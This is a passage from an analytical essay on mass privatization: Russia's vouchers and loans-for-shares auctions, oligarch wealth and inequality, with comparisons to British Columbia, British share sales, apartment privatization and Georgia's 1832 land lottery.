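Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) had also favored rapid mass privatization, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* they concluded that it is likely to cause massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country can already control such behavior. They thought it implausible that a country just leaving central planning could do so.

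Russia adopted laws to protect shareholders in 1995 and 1996, but enforcement was very weak. Kraakman and colleagues blame this partly on the people privatization had enriched. Managers and "kleptocrats" opposed a strong securities commission and tighter rules on self-dealing, and "what they didn't want, they didn't get". Giving away the companies before the courts worked had thus created a powerful group with an interest in keeping the courts weak.

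People who controlled a valuable company could still gain from weak courts if they owned only part of it. Managers of Gazprom, the giant gas producer, officially owned only 35 percent, by Kraakman and colleagues' figures. They would therefore bear 35 cents of the loss on each dollar they diverted from the company, and would come out ahead unless diverting it cost them more than 65 cents. Observers joked that there was no point in stealing Gazprom if you could make billions from owning it, but this would be true only if the managers could also count on keeping their shares, which was doubtful in a country with so little law.

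*After the Big Bang* (Hoff and Stiglitz 2004) models this second problem. Each person who controls a company chooses whether to build it up or strip it, and whether to support the rule of law. Those who build support it because they need enforceable contracts and secure property, while those who strip oppose it. In the paper's numerical example, if a fraction x of controllers strip, the rule of law takes hold with probability (1 − x)².

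In that example, building is worth 1 with law and 1/4 without it. Stripping is worth the same either way, but some controllers are better at it than others, so its value ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A controller strips if doing so is worth more than the expected value of building:

1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − x)²

If everyone expects nobody to strip companies, the rule of law is certain, building is worth 1, and nobody can do better by stripping. But a small doubt is enough to change this. If people expect 10 percent to strip, the chance of the rule of law drops to 81 percent and building is worth only 0.86, so 14 percent prefer to strip. Once people expect 14 percent, 20 percent strip, and then 27 percent. The share stops rising only at two-thirds, when the chance of the rule of law is one in nine and the average controller's expected wealth has fallen from 1 to about 0.56. Even the most skilled stripper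 is then no richer than everyone would have been under the rule of law, but no one can bring it about alone.

Hoff and Stiglitz use the model to explain why Russia did worse than some of its neighbors. Russia's oil and metals were easier to strip than factories because they need little processing and can be sold anywhere. Open capital markets also helped asset strippers, who could weaken the law at home and rely on foreign courts to protect what they had moved abroad. Capital flight from Russia averaged more than $15 billion to $20 billion a year from 1995 to 2001, or about 5 percent of national output. High interest rates made long-term investment even less attractive.

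A 1999 survey by the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development fits this account. It asked firms whether they were confident that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights in business disputes. In Russia 73 percent said no, compared with 55 percent in the Czech Republic and 25 percent in Poland. Hoff and Stiglitz also found that firms distrusted the legal system more, on average, in countries that exported more fuel and minerals. But they had data for only 14 countries, and they point out that weak law may increase dependence on raw materials, because it harms manufacturing more than it harms raw material production.

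In the model, only people who control companies have a say. It leaves out the tens of millions of Russians who owned small numbers of shares and would have gained from better courts. Perhaps their shares were worth too little to affect how they voted. A country where voters cared more about their shares might escape the trap, and Hoff and Stiglitz find that a few people who support the rule of law whatever their own interests lead a larger number of others to build.

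Shleifer and Treisman took a milder view of Russia in 2003, arguing that weak investor protection and corruption were typical of middle-income democracies, and of the United States for parts of the 19th century. Hoff and Stiglitz reply that legal historians regard the 19th century as a golden age of American contract law. Even if Shleifer and Treisman are right, shares that became safe decades later would do little for people who received vouchers in 1992 and had since sold their shares or seen the company emptied.

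### Did companies become more productive?

A company that cheats its shareholders can still be better run than it was under the state. *Post-Privatization Ownership Structure and Productivity in Russian Industrial Enterprises* (Earle, 1998) compares output per worker under different kinds of owners at 439 Russian enterprises, adjusting for each enterprise's earlier productivity. The World Bank had surveyed these enterprises in July 1994, just after the voucher program ended.

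In the simple comparison, private ownership went with higher productivity than state ownership. Most of the advantage came from managers' shares, and some from workers' shares. Among outsiders, only individual shareholders had a clear positive effect.

But managers and workers had been first in line for shares. They may have bought more of the companies they knew to be healthy, which would make their ownership look productive even if it had achieved nothing. Earle therefore estimated the effect of ownership from factors that helped determine who got the shares, such as each group's priority in the privatization process. Private ownership still raised productivity, by at least as much as in the earlier estimates, but the gain came from outsiders. The effects of managers' and workers' shares became statistically insignificant, the effect of dispersed individual shareholders weakened, and investment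 funds had a large positive effect.

This correction is reliable only if the factors influenced productivity solely through ownership. That is hard to guarantee, because whatever attracted a certain kind of buyer to a company may also have made it productive. The result for funds is particularly surprising because Frydman and colleagues found that Russian funds could rarely get a manager replaced. July 1994 was also very early to look for the effects of new owners. The study is reasonable evidence that privatization did some good, but weaker evidence about which owners were responsible.

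In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov followed 706 firms over a longer period, from 1992 to 1997. They found that firms with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and had higher labor productivity, though they call the findings only "weakly robust".

Kočenda and Svejnar, in *Ownership and Firm Performance after Large-Scale Privatization*, studied nearly all medium and large privatized Czech firms. They also found that concentrated ownership went with better performance, but the results differed by the owner's nationality. Concentrated foreign owners increased sales and profits, while domestic private owners did no better than the state and cut sales and labor costs without raising profits. Kočenda's separate study had found that concentration alone explained little. Together, the Czech results suggest that a large owner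 can help, depending on who the owner is.

Widely spread ownership has few defenders in this literature. Voucher privatization gave Sellier & Bellot, a Czech ammunition maker, many small owners in 1993. Jandik and Rennie (2005) blame the company's poor management and weak results on this dispersion, combined with deficient laws, accounting and capital markets. The dispersion also made it harder for a large owner to emerge and take charge. The World Bank later called its faith in vouchers misplaced, or at least overemphasized. It concluded from Poland, Czechoslovakia and Russia that control over managers had been essential, and that rules, surveillance, foreign investors and competition had worked better than a change of ownership alone.

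When a large shareholder made a company more productive, small shareholders may not have received much of the gain, because the large shareholder could keep it. Bena and Hanousek (2006), in *Rent Extraction by Large Shareholders*, compared the dividends of Czech companies with different kinds of owners and concluded that large shareholders took value from firms at the expense of minority shareholders.

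### Fewer owners or better enforcement

Anyone who wants to keep ownership equal therefore faces a tradeoff. A controller with a large stake has less reason to steal, but that stake leaves less of the company for everyone else to own. Suppose a company earns 100, the controller can divert all of it, and citizens own the shares the controller doesn't.

| Controller's stake | Cost of diverting a dollar | Better choice for the controller | Controller gets | Citizens get | Lost |
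|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 cents | Divert | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 75% | 30 cents | Pay dividends | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 20% | 85 cents | Pay dividends | 20 | 80 | 0 |

Where insiders can easily divert a company's money, citizens are better off owning 25 percent of the company than 80 percent. This is the most serious argument for letting a few owners buy up the shares, and it does not depend on those owners being better managers. But citizens do best when they keep their 80 percent and diversion is difficult. Concentrated ownership can substitute for working courts, auditors and regulators, but citizens give up most of their shares in exchange, and it does nothing to stop looting through loans.

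A single public fund would not necessarily avoid the choice, because its officials' interests could differ from the fund's. If the fund held half of a company on behalf of all citizens equally, it would gain 50 cents from every dollar it kept the controller from diverting, enough reason to hire good lawyers. But its officials, like the Czech fund managers, would personally gain little from honest work. A controller who owned 20 percent of the company and spent 30 cents to divert each dollar could pay them almost 50 cents per diverted dollar to look away and still profit.

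## Loans for shares: how the most valuable companies were kept out of the equal distribution

Russians who kept their shares often lost the profits to insiders, and they never received some of the most valuable shares. The state had kept large stakes in oil and metals companies out of the voucher auctions. In late 1995 it pledged a dozen of these stakes as collateral for loans from bankers and company managers. The state did not repay the loans, and the lenders then sold the shares, usually to themselves.

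### How the loans worked

By September 1995, privatization had raised about $36 million of the $1.9 billion that the government had budgeted, and parliament had banned the sale of the state's oil shares. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested a way around the ban. The political scientist Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, describes the steps:

1. The government auctioned the right to lend it money. The winner received a block of shares in one company as collateral and managed the block in trust.
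2. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loan and take the shares back.
3. If it did not repay, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit.

The first list had 43 companies, but most of the managers got their companies removed. Four of the remaining 16 attracted no bids. The government borrowed about $800 million against stakes in the other 12.

The 30 percent commission gave the lender little incentive to seek a good price. Suppose a lender holds shares worth $300 million against a loan of $100 million. If it sells them at full value, it earns $60 million, which is 30 percent of the $200 million above the loan. If it sells them to its own front company for $110 million, it owes the state $7 million of the $10 million profit. It has then paid $107 million, including the loan, for shares worth $300 million, a gain of $193 million.

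The five main stakes went as follows. The market values are Treisman's estimates from share prices at the time.

| Company | Stake | Winner | State received | Market value, October 1995 | Market value, August–September 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a banker | $160 million | $291 million | $298 million |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Potanin | $230 million | $264 million | $321 million |
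| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky, a businessman | $107 million | $128 million | $230 million |
| Lukoil (oil) | 5% | Its managers | $41 million | $383 million | $340 million |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its managers | $88 million | $288 million | $795 million |

Nearly all of this money came from the original loans. The second auction brought the state under $1 million more for Yukos and nothing more for Surgutneftegaz.

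A stake of the same size in Yukos would have been worth $14.8 billion at 2003 prices, and one in Sibneft $6.7 billion. Five percent of Lukoil was worth $3.2 billion in 2008. But the Yukos stake would have sold for only $106 million at the end of 1999 and the Norilsk Nickel stake for $179 million, less than the winners had paid.

### Shutting out other bidders

The auction for Surgutneftegaz took place in the Siberian town of Surgut. The organizers barred one bidder over a problem with its paperwork, and the local airport closed that day, so no one else could easily fly in. The company's own pension fund won.

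Elsewhere, the winner was often a front for the organization running the auction, and the winning bid was only slightly above the starting price. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show that he had offered tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more. The pattern is hard to explain by paperwork alone, though some disqualifications may have been justified, because it was unclear whether every bidder had the cash. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) reports that the people in charge excluded better offers from some of the men who later became Russia's largest owners.

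Foreign investors mostly stayed away by choice. Berezovsky looked for partners at Mercedes, at Daewoo and among New York investment bankers, and found none.

### The election between the two auctions

Russia was due to elect a president in June 1996, after the loans but before any sale of the shares. Many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win and cancel the deals, probably without compensation. The lenders therefore had a strong reason to help President Yeltsin win. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister who disliked how the auctions were run, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme.

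Treisman doubts that the scheme was needed to win rich businessmen's support for Yeltsin. They already had good reason to fear the Communists, and Vladimir Gusinsky, who won nothing in the auctions, still used his television network to help Yeltsin. However, one episode suggests that the lenders' support was conditional. In April 1996, after the prime minister and the head of the privatization agency had publicly discussed repaying the loans, leading businessmen called on all sides to cooperate and met with Zyuganov, possibly to scare the government.

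The election also cannot explain why the government gave up the shares after Yeltsin had won. By August and September, the five main stakes were worth almost $2 billion on the stock market, and the government could have reclaimed them by repaying about $553 million in loans. It let the lenders sell them instead and received another $74 million. Even if it had resold the shares at a third below the market price, it would have had about $760 million left after repaying the loans.

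Treisman calls this a puzzle. He guesses that the reformers were too preoccupied with getting Yeltsin through heart surgery to confront the lenders. The government was also very short of cash, and Potanin had joined it. No specific allegation of a bribe has surfaced, although two media owners who fell out with the reformers in 1997 had a strong motive to publish one.

### What an equal distribution leaves out

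People could use vouchers to buy only what the state offered for vouchers. Suppose the state holds back a fraction h of the value of all companies and a tiny group acquires it, while everyone receives an equal part of the rest. The Gini coefficient of ownership is then h, even if nobody ever sells a share.

Honest auctions would still have sold the shares to a few buyers, because most Russians had no savings left to bid with. Guriev and Rachinsky write that the younger winners had made their first money in the late 1980s by exploiting the gap between state-controlled and market prices, and that by 1992 most of them owned trading companies, banks or investment funds. Fair bidding would have raised more money for the state, and citizens might have benefited through the budget.

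At 1995 stock market prices, the stakes in all 12 companies were worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or about $10 to $13 for each Russian. A voucher sold for roughly that much in mid-1993, so including these stakes in the giveaway would have been like giving everyone a second voucher. Ten years later the same stakes made up about 7 percent of a far larger stock market, or about $260 a person. But many citizens would have sold their shares long before then, and the companies might have grown less under millions of small owners.

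### How well does the defense of the scheme hold up?

Treisman challenges the usual account, in which the scheme created the oligarchs, businessmen rich enough to influence national politics, and let them loot Russia's best companies. He agrees that the auctions looked corrupt and that the winners then used foul means to squeeze out small shareholders. But he argues that the scheme was small, that most of the prices were not unusually low, that the old managers gained the most, and that the companies later did very well. He draws partly on earlier work with Shleifer, an adviser to the voucher program.

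The pledged shares made up only 8 to 10 percent of the stock market's value, and the 12 companies' revenues came to less than 9 percent of Russia's GDP. These figures are correct but understate what the buyers got, because a block of 40 or 50 percent could give its owner control of the whole company, and the winners used that control to acquire much of the remaining stock. By Guriev and Rachinsky's figures, an oligarch who was a firm's largest owner in 2003 controlled 79 percent of it on average.

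Buyers paid 45 percent less than the October 1995 share price for Yukos, 16 percent less for Sibneft and 13 percent less for Norilsk Nickel. Treisman points out that governments in other emerging markets sold shares at an average discount of about 34 percent. But those were share issues, in which many investors can split the discount, while here a single buyer got all of it. The market price is also too low a benchmark, because it reflected small shareholders' fear of insiders, and the buyer of a controlling block would become an insider.

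Political risk is a better defense of the 1995 prices. If a buyer saw a 45 percent chance that a Communist president would cancel the deal without compensation, paying 45 percent less than the market price was fair. The investor George Soros reportedly offered to bet a hundred to one that this would happen. But the risk had largely passed by September 1996, when the government gave up its right to take the shares back.

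At 1995 share prices, the managers of Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz received discounts worth $542 million, compared with $185 million for Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin together. The managers' figure may be too high, because the winner at Surgutneftegaz, the company's pension fund, also had to pay $227 million of the company's overdue taxes within ten days. If the fund used its own money, the managers' combined discount falls to about $406 million, still more than twice what the three outsiders got.

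Managers could gain at least as much from vouchers as from loans for shares. Gazprom acquired 10 percent of its own shares in return for vouchers and later sold them very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives. That block was worth $430 million at October 1995 prices. Lukoil's managers and employees held at least 36 percent of their company by 1996, and only about a seventh of that stake came from loans for shares.

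The ranking looks different if we measure fortunes instead of discounts. Guriev and Rachinsky estimated the wealth of the 22 largest private owners or groups of partners in the spring of 2004:

| Owner | Main company | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Khodorkovsky | Yukos | $24.4 billion |
| Roman Abramovich, at first Berezovsky's junior partner | Sibneft | $12.5 billion |
| Potanin and Mikhail Prokhorov | Norilsk Nickel | $10.8 billion |
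| Vagit Alekperov | Lukoil | $5.6 billion |
| Vladimir Bogdanov | Surgutneftegaz | $2.2 billion |
| The other 17 | Various | $54.3 billion |

The first three were the richest on the list, and the five winners of loans for shares held half of its total wealth. Treisman notes that only 8 of Russia's 87 billionaires in 2008 had anything to do with the scheme. Most oligarchs became rich in other ways, but the scheme's winners became exceptionally rich. Some of their wealth came from later purchases and rising oil and metal prices rather than from the auctions themselves.

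Between 1999 and 2003, oil output rose 62 percent at the three companies that oligarchs had acquired through the scheme, 46 percent at Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz, which their old managers still ran, and 15 percent at three state-owned companies. This is good evidence that the new owners did not simply run their companies down. It is weaker evidence that Russia needed the oligarchs, because output at Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz grew about three-quarters as much.

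The profit figures are more dramatic but less reliable. Yukos reported 36 times as much pretax profit in 2001 as in 1996. But owners who have bought out the other shareholders no longer need to hide profits from them, so part of the increase may come from fuller reporting.

Guriev and Rachinsky compared the performance of about 1,000 industrial firms. In 2002, productivity grew about 8 percentage points more in firms controlled by oligarchs than in firms with other private Russian owners, after allowing for industry and region. They found no significant difference in earlier years. They warn that oligarchs may have picked firms with better prospects, or may have benefited from political connections rather than good management.

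Higher output also does not show who should have owned the companies. A citizen without shares could gain from Yukos's growth through taxes and wages but had no claim on the $14.8 billion.

### How concentrated ownership became

For a World Bank project, Guriev and Rachinsky traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003. They followed chains of holding companies, many of which led offshore, until they reached people, governments or foreign firms. The 22 largest private Russian owners accounted for 39 percent of these firms' sales and 42 percent of their jobs.

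| Industry | Share of sales controlled by the 22 largest private owners |
|---|---|
| Nonferrous metals, except aluminum | 92% |
| Aluminum | 80% |
| Iron and steel | 78% |
| Oil | 72% |
| Cars and trucks | 71% |
| Machinery | 12% |
| Natural gas | 1% |

Gas is so low on the list because the state still dominated Gazprom. The survey covered only large firms, so the 39 percent figure probably overstates the oligarchs' share of the whole economy. But the method also understates their control, because it credits someone who owns 60 percent of a firm with only 60 percent of its sales, although such an owner controls all of it. Braguinsky, in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia*, objects that the study covers only 22 groups, mostly at a single moment. That matters more for explaining how people became oligarchs than for measuring how much they owned.

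The ten largest families or groups owned 60 percent of Russia's stock market in June 2003. No other country with comparable data had a higher figure. In Indonesia in the 1990s, the ten largest families, including that of its ruler, Suharto, owned 58 percent. The share was below 35 percent in every continental European country and below 10 percent in the United States and Britain.

### How much of Russia's inequality came from the scheme?

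*From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) combined household surveys, tax records and national accounts to estimate how income was divided among Russians.

| Share of national income | Around 1990 | 1996 | Around 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | under 25% | over 45% | 45–50% |
| Richest 1% | under 6% | about 16% | 20–22% |
| Poorest 50% | about 30% | under 10% | about 18% |

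The figures for the 1990s are less certain than the later ones because usable national tax tables begin only in 2008, so estimates for earlier years rely on corrected surveys.

Most of the change came too early for loans for shares to have caused it. The share of the richest tenth had risen by more than 20 percentage points by 1996, and the lenders could not sell the shares before that September. Inflation better explains the early years. Prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, while many pensions and low wages lagged far behind. Household savings, which had been worth 70 to 80 percent of a year's national income, became almost worthless.

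Voucher sales probably added little to measured income inequality before 1996, because vouchers were cheap and few companies paid dividends. Vouchers mattered more for control of companies and for the profits that insiders diverted, most of which would not appear in surveys or tax records.

Novokmet and colleagues think it plausible that Russia became more unequal than its neighbors because a few people bought up vouchers cheaply and made favorable deals with the state. They say their data cannot separate these causes from others, such as wider gaps in pay. The Czech case suggests that vouchers alone were not enough to make a country as unequal as Russia. The Czechs also gave away much of their industry, yet the richest 1 percent in the Czech Republic, Poland and Hungary now receive only about 10 to 14 percent of income. Part of the difference from Russia is that foreigners own many of these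 countries' companies, so the profits go to rich people elsewhere.

The richest 1 percent's share of income kept rising after 1996 and peaked at over 26 percent in 2008. Loans for shares could have contributed, but the scheme probably accounts directly for no more than about 1 point of the 20-point increase between 1989 and 2008. The five winners' $55.5 billion equaled about 13 percent of Russia's GDP in 2004, so it would have earned them about 0.65 percent of national income at a 5 percent return and about 1.3 percent at a 10 percent return. This estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as the winners' influence on taxes and laws.

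The scheme explains much more of the wealth at the very top. Russian billionaires' fortunes equaled 25 to 40 percent of national income between 2005 and 2015, compared with 5 to 15 percent in the United States, Germany and France. The evidence on wealth below the billionaires is poor. Credit Suisse estimated that the richest tenth owned 83 percent of Russia's wealth, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Named World's Most Unequal Economy* (2019). But Novokmet and colleagues could not work out how Credit Suisse calculated its figures, and they call their own wealth shares fragile, partly because rich Russians keep so much abroad. They estimate that offshore wealth equaled about 85 percent of national income in 2015, roughly as much as all the financial assets that Russian households officially owned at home.

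Inequality in Russia remains high. The Gini coefficient of income rose to 0.419 in 2025, just short of the record of 0.422, according to a research group quoted in The Moscow Times' *Income Inequality in Russia Approaching Record Highs, Research Group Says* (2026). The true level is probably higher, since official figures tend to miss the largest incomes. The Moscow Times also reported that *Forbes* counted a record 155 Russian billionaires in 2026, worth $695.5 billion in total.

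### Owners without public support

In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88 percent of Russians thought that all large fortunes had been acquired illegally, and 77 percent wanted to revise the results of privatization at least partly. Loans for shares cannot be the only reason for this discontent, because Hungarians were even less willing to accept the results of privatization, though theirs had caused much less scandal. In a survey of 28 post-communist countries that Treisman cites, 18.5 percent of Russians and 13.3 percent of Hungarians wanted to leave privatized companies with their current owners with no changes.

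This hostility made the new owners dependent on the state. In July 2000 President Putin informally offered not to reopen privatization if the oligarchs paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him. Khodorkovsky publicly criticized corruption in Putin's administration and supported opposition parties, and in 2003 the authorities arrested him. Yukos shares fell to about a fifth of their earlier price, although oil was at a record high. The tax authorities then broke up the company, and the state-owned oil company Rosneft took over much of it. Ordinary Russians received no shares in the breakup, just as they had received none of the pledged stake in 1995.

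## Giveaways under stronger law, and of things people use themselves

Russia had weak courts and also let people sell their claims immediately, so its record alone is not enough to determine which caused the damage. British Columbia and Britain distributed shares to millions of new owners under working courts and securities laws. If weak law was the only cause, the first recipients should have kept most of those shares. Russia also gave people the apartments they already lived in, during the same years and under the same courts, and that giveaway ended very differently from the first.

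### Five free shares in British Columbia

In the early 1970s a left-wing government in British Columbia, a Canadian province of about 2.5 million people, acquired pulp mills, sawmills and part of a gas pipeline company, largely to save jobs. Its conservative successor put these holdings and some oil and gas exploration rights into a new company, the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation, and in 1979 offered the public free shares in it. Durrant (1979) described the rules that January in a newspaper article, *Premier Bennett's big BCRIC handout*. Any Canadian citizen who had lived in the province for a year could claim five shares, as could people who had applied for citizenship. Mothers or guardians could claim for children. Residents could also buy up to 5,000 more shares.

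About 87 percent of residents took the free shares, according to BCBusiness' *1970s*, and they bought another C$487 million worth at C$6 each. Those purchases came to about 81 million shares, compared with roughly 10 million free ones, so only about a ninth of the company was equally distributed from the first day.

An opposition politician, speaking in the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia's *1979 Legislative Session* (1979), put the number of buyers at a little over 60,000. If that was right, about 3 percent of the shareholders held almost nine-tenths of the shares in public hands, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.86 or higher. With twice as many buyers, it would still have been above 0.8. This inequality arose before anyone had sold a free share, because people with savings had bought additional shares.

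The $6 price also diluted the recipients' shares. Four investment firms had appraised the original assets at $151.5 million, and the government accepted 15 million shares for them, or about $10.10 a share. Durrant's newspaper accordingly described the gift as fifty dollars' worth. After buyers paid $487 million for 81 million new shares, each share was backed by about $6.64 in assets. If the appraisal was right, the low price shifted about $17 of each recipient's $50 to those who could afford to buy more shares, without any insider having to cheat.

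The free shares had no votes either. They came as bearer certificates, which belong to whoever holds the paper, and the company's founding statute, the Government of British Columbia's *Resource Investment Corporation* (1979), excluded such shares from its definition of a voting share. A holder needed 100 shares, worth $600, to register and vote. The minister defending the bill said that notices, annual reports and proxy forms would cost $3 to $5 per shareholder, or about $12 million a year in total. The opposition replied that the company could print its notices in newspapers. Still, the minister had a point about tiny equal claims, since these costs would have used up 10 to 17 percent of the value of a $30 holding every year.

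The law did protect the company from a takeover, by barring anyone from building up the large blocks of shares that Russian managers and bankers acquired. Premier Bill Bennett told the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia that only Canadians could own the shares and that no person or group could hold more than 1 percent, or 3 percent for pension plans and trusts.

The shares reached $9 by early 1980, then fell below $4 by the fall of 1982 and below $3 in 1984. A share consolidation in 1995 wiped them out. The company had spent heavily on forestry and coal, and some shareholders thought at the time that it was bidding too much. The premier had hoped people would remain owners, but those who sold came out ahead. Five free shares were worth $45 at the peak and nothing at the end. It is hard to know how many people sold, because bearer certificates leave no register of owners.

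### Britain's new shareholders

Margaret Thatcher's governments sold state companies, but often at prices so low that buying shares was close to receiving a gift. Buyers had paid a first installment of 50 pence a share when British Telecom (BT) joined the stock market in 1984, and the price closed at 93 pence on the first day. Gratton-Lavoie lists wider share ownership among the government's declared goals, and also lists the loyalty bonuses and discounts it used to get people to buy and hold shares. The number of Britons who owned shares rose from about 3 million in 1979 to about 11 million by the early 1990s.

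Many of the new owners sold their shares almost at once. Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials, went from about 62,000 shareholders to about 10,000 within roughly a month of its sale in 1982. British Aerospace went from about 158,000 to about 27,000 within a year. More buyers kept their shares in the later and larger sales, which offered more generous bonuses for holding them.

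The closest British parallel to the vouchers came from building societies, lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. When a society turned itself into a bank, it gave its members shares. Abbey National gave 100 free shares to each of about 5.5 million members in 1989, and Halifax gave shares worth more than £2,000 on average to over 7 million people in 1997. Abbey had about 1.8 million small shareholders left when the Spanish bank Santander bought it in 2004. None of the converted societies survives as an independent company. Other banks bought most of them, and in 2008 the state took over Northern Rock, whose shareholders received nothing.

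All this did little to change who owned British companies. Individuals held 54 percent of London-listed shares in 1963 and about 11 percent in 2010, according to official figures reported by Investment Week. Their share fell from about 28 percent in 1981 to 20 percent in 1990, even as the number of individual shareholders more than tripled. The latest estimate, in the Office for National Statistics bulletin *Ownership of UK quoted shares* (2026), is that individuals held 11.6 percent and overseas investors 58.8 percent at the end of 2024.

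These figures show only that in Britain, as in Russia, the number of shareholders is a poor guide to how much they own. The figures are not evidence that a few rich people bought out everyone else. The decline began in the 1960s, as the ONS notes, well before privatization. Many Britons also own shares indirectly through pension funds, and some of the overseas owners are other countries' savers. Changes in method make the older figures hard to compare.

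The quick sellers did not necessarily lose, either. Hardman & Co's *Privatisation* (2020) notes that BT's shares stood in 2020 at about their 1984 price, before counting dividends. Railtrack's shareholders got about 15 percent of their shares' peak value when the government took back the rail network company. These were among the worst performers, but a new investor with shares in only one or two companies could not know whether theirs would do as badly.

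People therefore still sold under strong law, but the law changed the price they got and who could profit from buying. A Russian who sold a voucher accepted a price that reflected the expectation that almost everything would be stolen, while a Halifax member who sold received roughly what a pension fund thought the shares were worth. In Britain, anyone who acquires 30 percent of a listed company's votes must offer to buy out the other shareholders, which gives those shareholders a share of whatever control is worth to the buyer.

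### Apartments given to the people living in them

A Russian law of July 1991 let tenants of state apartments become their owners, soon entirely free of charge. Vouchers expired in 1994, but parliament kept extending the deadline for apartments and abolished it in 2017. People who never applied could stay on as tenants, so nobody had to decide in a hurry or during the worst inflation.

Private owners held about a third of Russia's housing in 1990 and about nine-tenths by the mid-2010s. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that private housing was worth less than half a year's national income in 1990 and about two years' income in 2015. Housing was by far the most valuable thing most families owned.

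Many other post-communist countries sold apartments to their tenants for a small fraction of their value, and Estonia let people pay with vouchers earned through years of work. More than nine in ten people in Romania, Slovakia and Hungary now live in a home their household owns, compared with about seven in ten across the European Union and fewer than half in Germany. Privatization does not account for all of this ownership, because many rural families owned their houses throughout the communist period.

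Apartment owners were often as short of cash as voucher holders, but they were less likely to sell because they needed somewhere to live. A family with unpaid bills and an investor with savings could both gain if the family sold its apartment and rented it back, since the family needed the money sooner. But the family would have to trust the new landlord not to evict them or raise the rent, and if they moved instead, they would have to find another home. Voucher holders could sell without losing anything they used in daily life.

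Apartment owners also had less reason to sell cheaply out of distrust. Voucher holders did so partly because they expected managers to take the profits, but an apartment gives its owner shelter directly, with no manager who could divert the benefit. Owners also knew what they had, because they had lived in it for years, and they could find out what a neighbor's apartment had sold for.

Communal apartments, where several families each had a room and shared a kitchen, are an exception that supports this account. A large apartment in central Moscow or St. Petersburg was worth much more whole than as separate rooms, so in the 1990s dealers bought up many of them by finding each family a home elsewhere. The dealers needed every family to agree, so the last one could hold out for a better home. An investor collecting vouchers never needed any particular person's consent.

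Ownership became widespread, but wealth was still unequal. Each family got the home it occupied, whether that was four rooms near the Kremlin or two in a dying Arctic mining town. Families still on the waiting list got nothing. Criminals used trickery or force to take homes from some elderly people and alcoholics who lived alone.

Ownership of homes can also become more concentrated over time. In 1980, British tenants of public housing gained the right to buy their homes at a large discount, and nearly two million eventually did. By the late 2010s, private landlords were renting out about 40 percent of the former public apartments in England for which local councils had figures.

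### Georgia's land lottery

The American state of Georgia gave away most of its territory by lottery in the early nineteenth century, after speculators had bribed officials and legislators to obtain public land. It took the land from the Creek and Cherokee nations and drove them out. Black and Native American people could not take part, so only the white population had equal chances.

The 1832 lottery is the best documented. Officials put about 85,000 slips with entrants' names into one drum, and slips for 18,309 parcels, plus enough blanks to match, into another. They drew from both at once, and an entrant whose name was drawn with a parcel won it. Nearly every eligible man registered, and about one in five won. A winner paid an $18 fee for 160 acres and could sell the land at once without seeing it.

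A lottery creates inequality on purpose, but because the winners were chosen only by chance, comparing them with the losers shows how a large, freely sellable grant affects people of every kind. In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) found 14,306 men in the 1850 census who had probably been eligible, and matched 1,758 of them to the published list of winners. They then compared the winners' wealth in land and slaves with the losers'.

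Eighteen years after the draw, winners were on average about $700 richer than losers. That is close to the estimated value of a parcel, so winners as a group had kept roughly what they were given, whether as land or in another form. But the poorest third of winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. Winners were about $200 richer at the middle of the distribution and more than $500 richer in its upper part. By several measures, including the Gini coefficient, wealth was more unequal among winners than among losers. If every winner had kept the value of his parcel, the grants would have reduced relative inequality, because $700 would have increased a poor man's wealth by a larger proportion than a planter's.

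Bleakley and Ferrie tested several explanations. Poor winners had claimed their land as often as rich ones, and the prize was large enough to start a farm. For bad luck alone to explain the result, it would have had to wipe out the winnings of the poorest at a rate of about 15 percent a year. At that rate, over 80 percent of the poorest men should have ended the 1850s with almost nothing, but fewer than 30 percent did. Bleakley and Ferrie think it more likely that people differed in qualities that help them keep wealth, such as patience, farming skill or a dislike of reckless gambles, but they cannot separate the effects of these qualities with their data.

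They caution that the census shows two distributions, not what each man would have had with different luck. Some men who would have been poor may have become comfortable, while an equal number who would have been comfortable may have lost everything. That seems less likely than the simple reading, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

The prize was worth about five years of an unskilled laborer's pay, but the gains did not reach the next generation. *Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie 2016) followed the families for nearly fifty years. Winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school, and their sons ended up no richer or more literate than the losers' sons. If winners had divided the extra wealth among their children, each son should have been about $140 richer in 1870. Bleakley and Ferrie can rule out a gap of that size under reasonable assumptions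 about discounting.

The parcels lasted much longer than the families' gains. Their size had varied by lottery, from 40 to 490 acres. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, compared neighboring areas and found that the original parcel size predicted average farm size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years. The effect disappeared only after 150 years. In one district of Thomas County, surveyors had divided part of the land into 490-acre parcels and part into 250-acre ones, and 34 years later about four in ten parcels in each part still had their original size.

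The original farm sizes were inefficient. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the mismatch between actual and efficient sizes lowered land values by about 20 percent in 1880. Farmers had not corrected the mismatch because enlarging a farm requires adjoining land, and the lottery had given every neighboring parcel to a different stranger.

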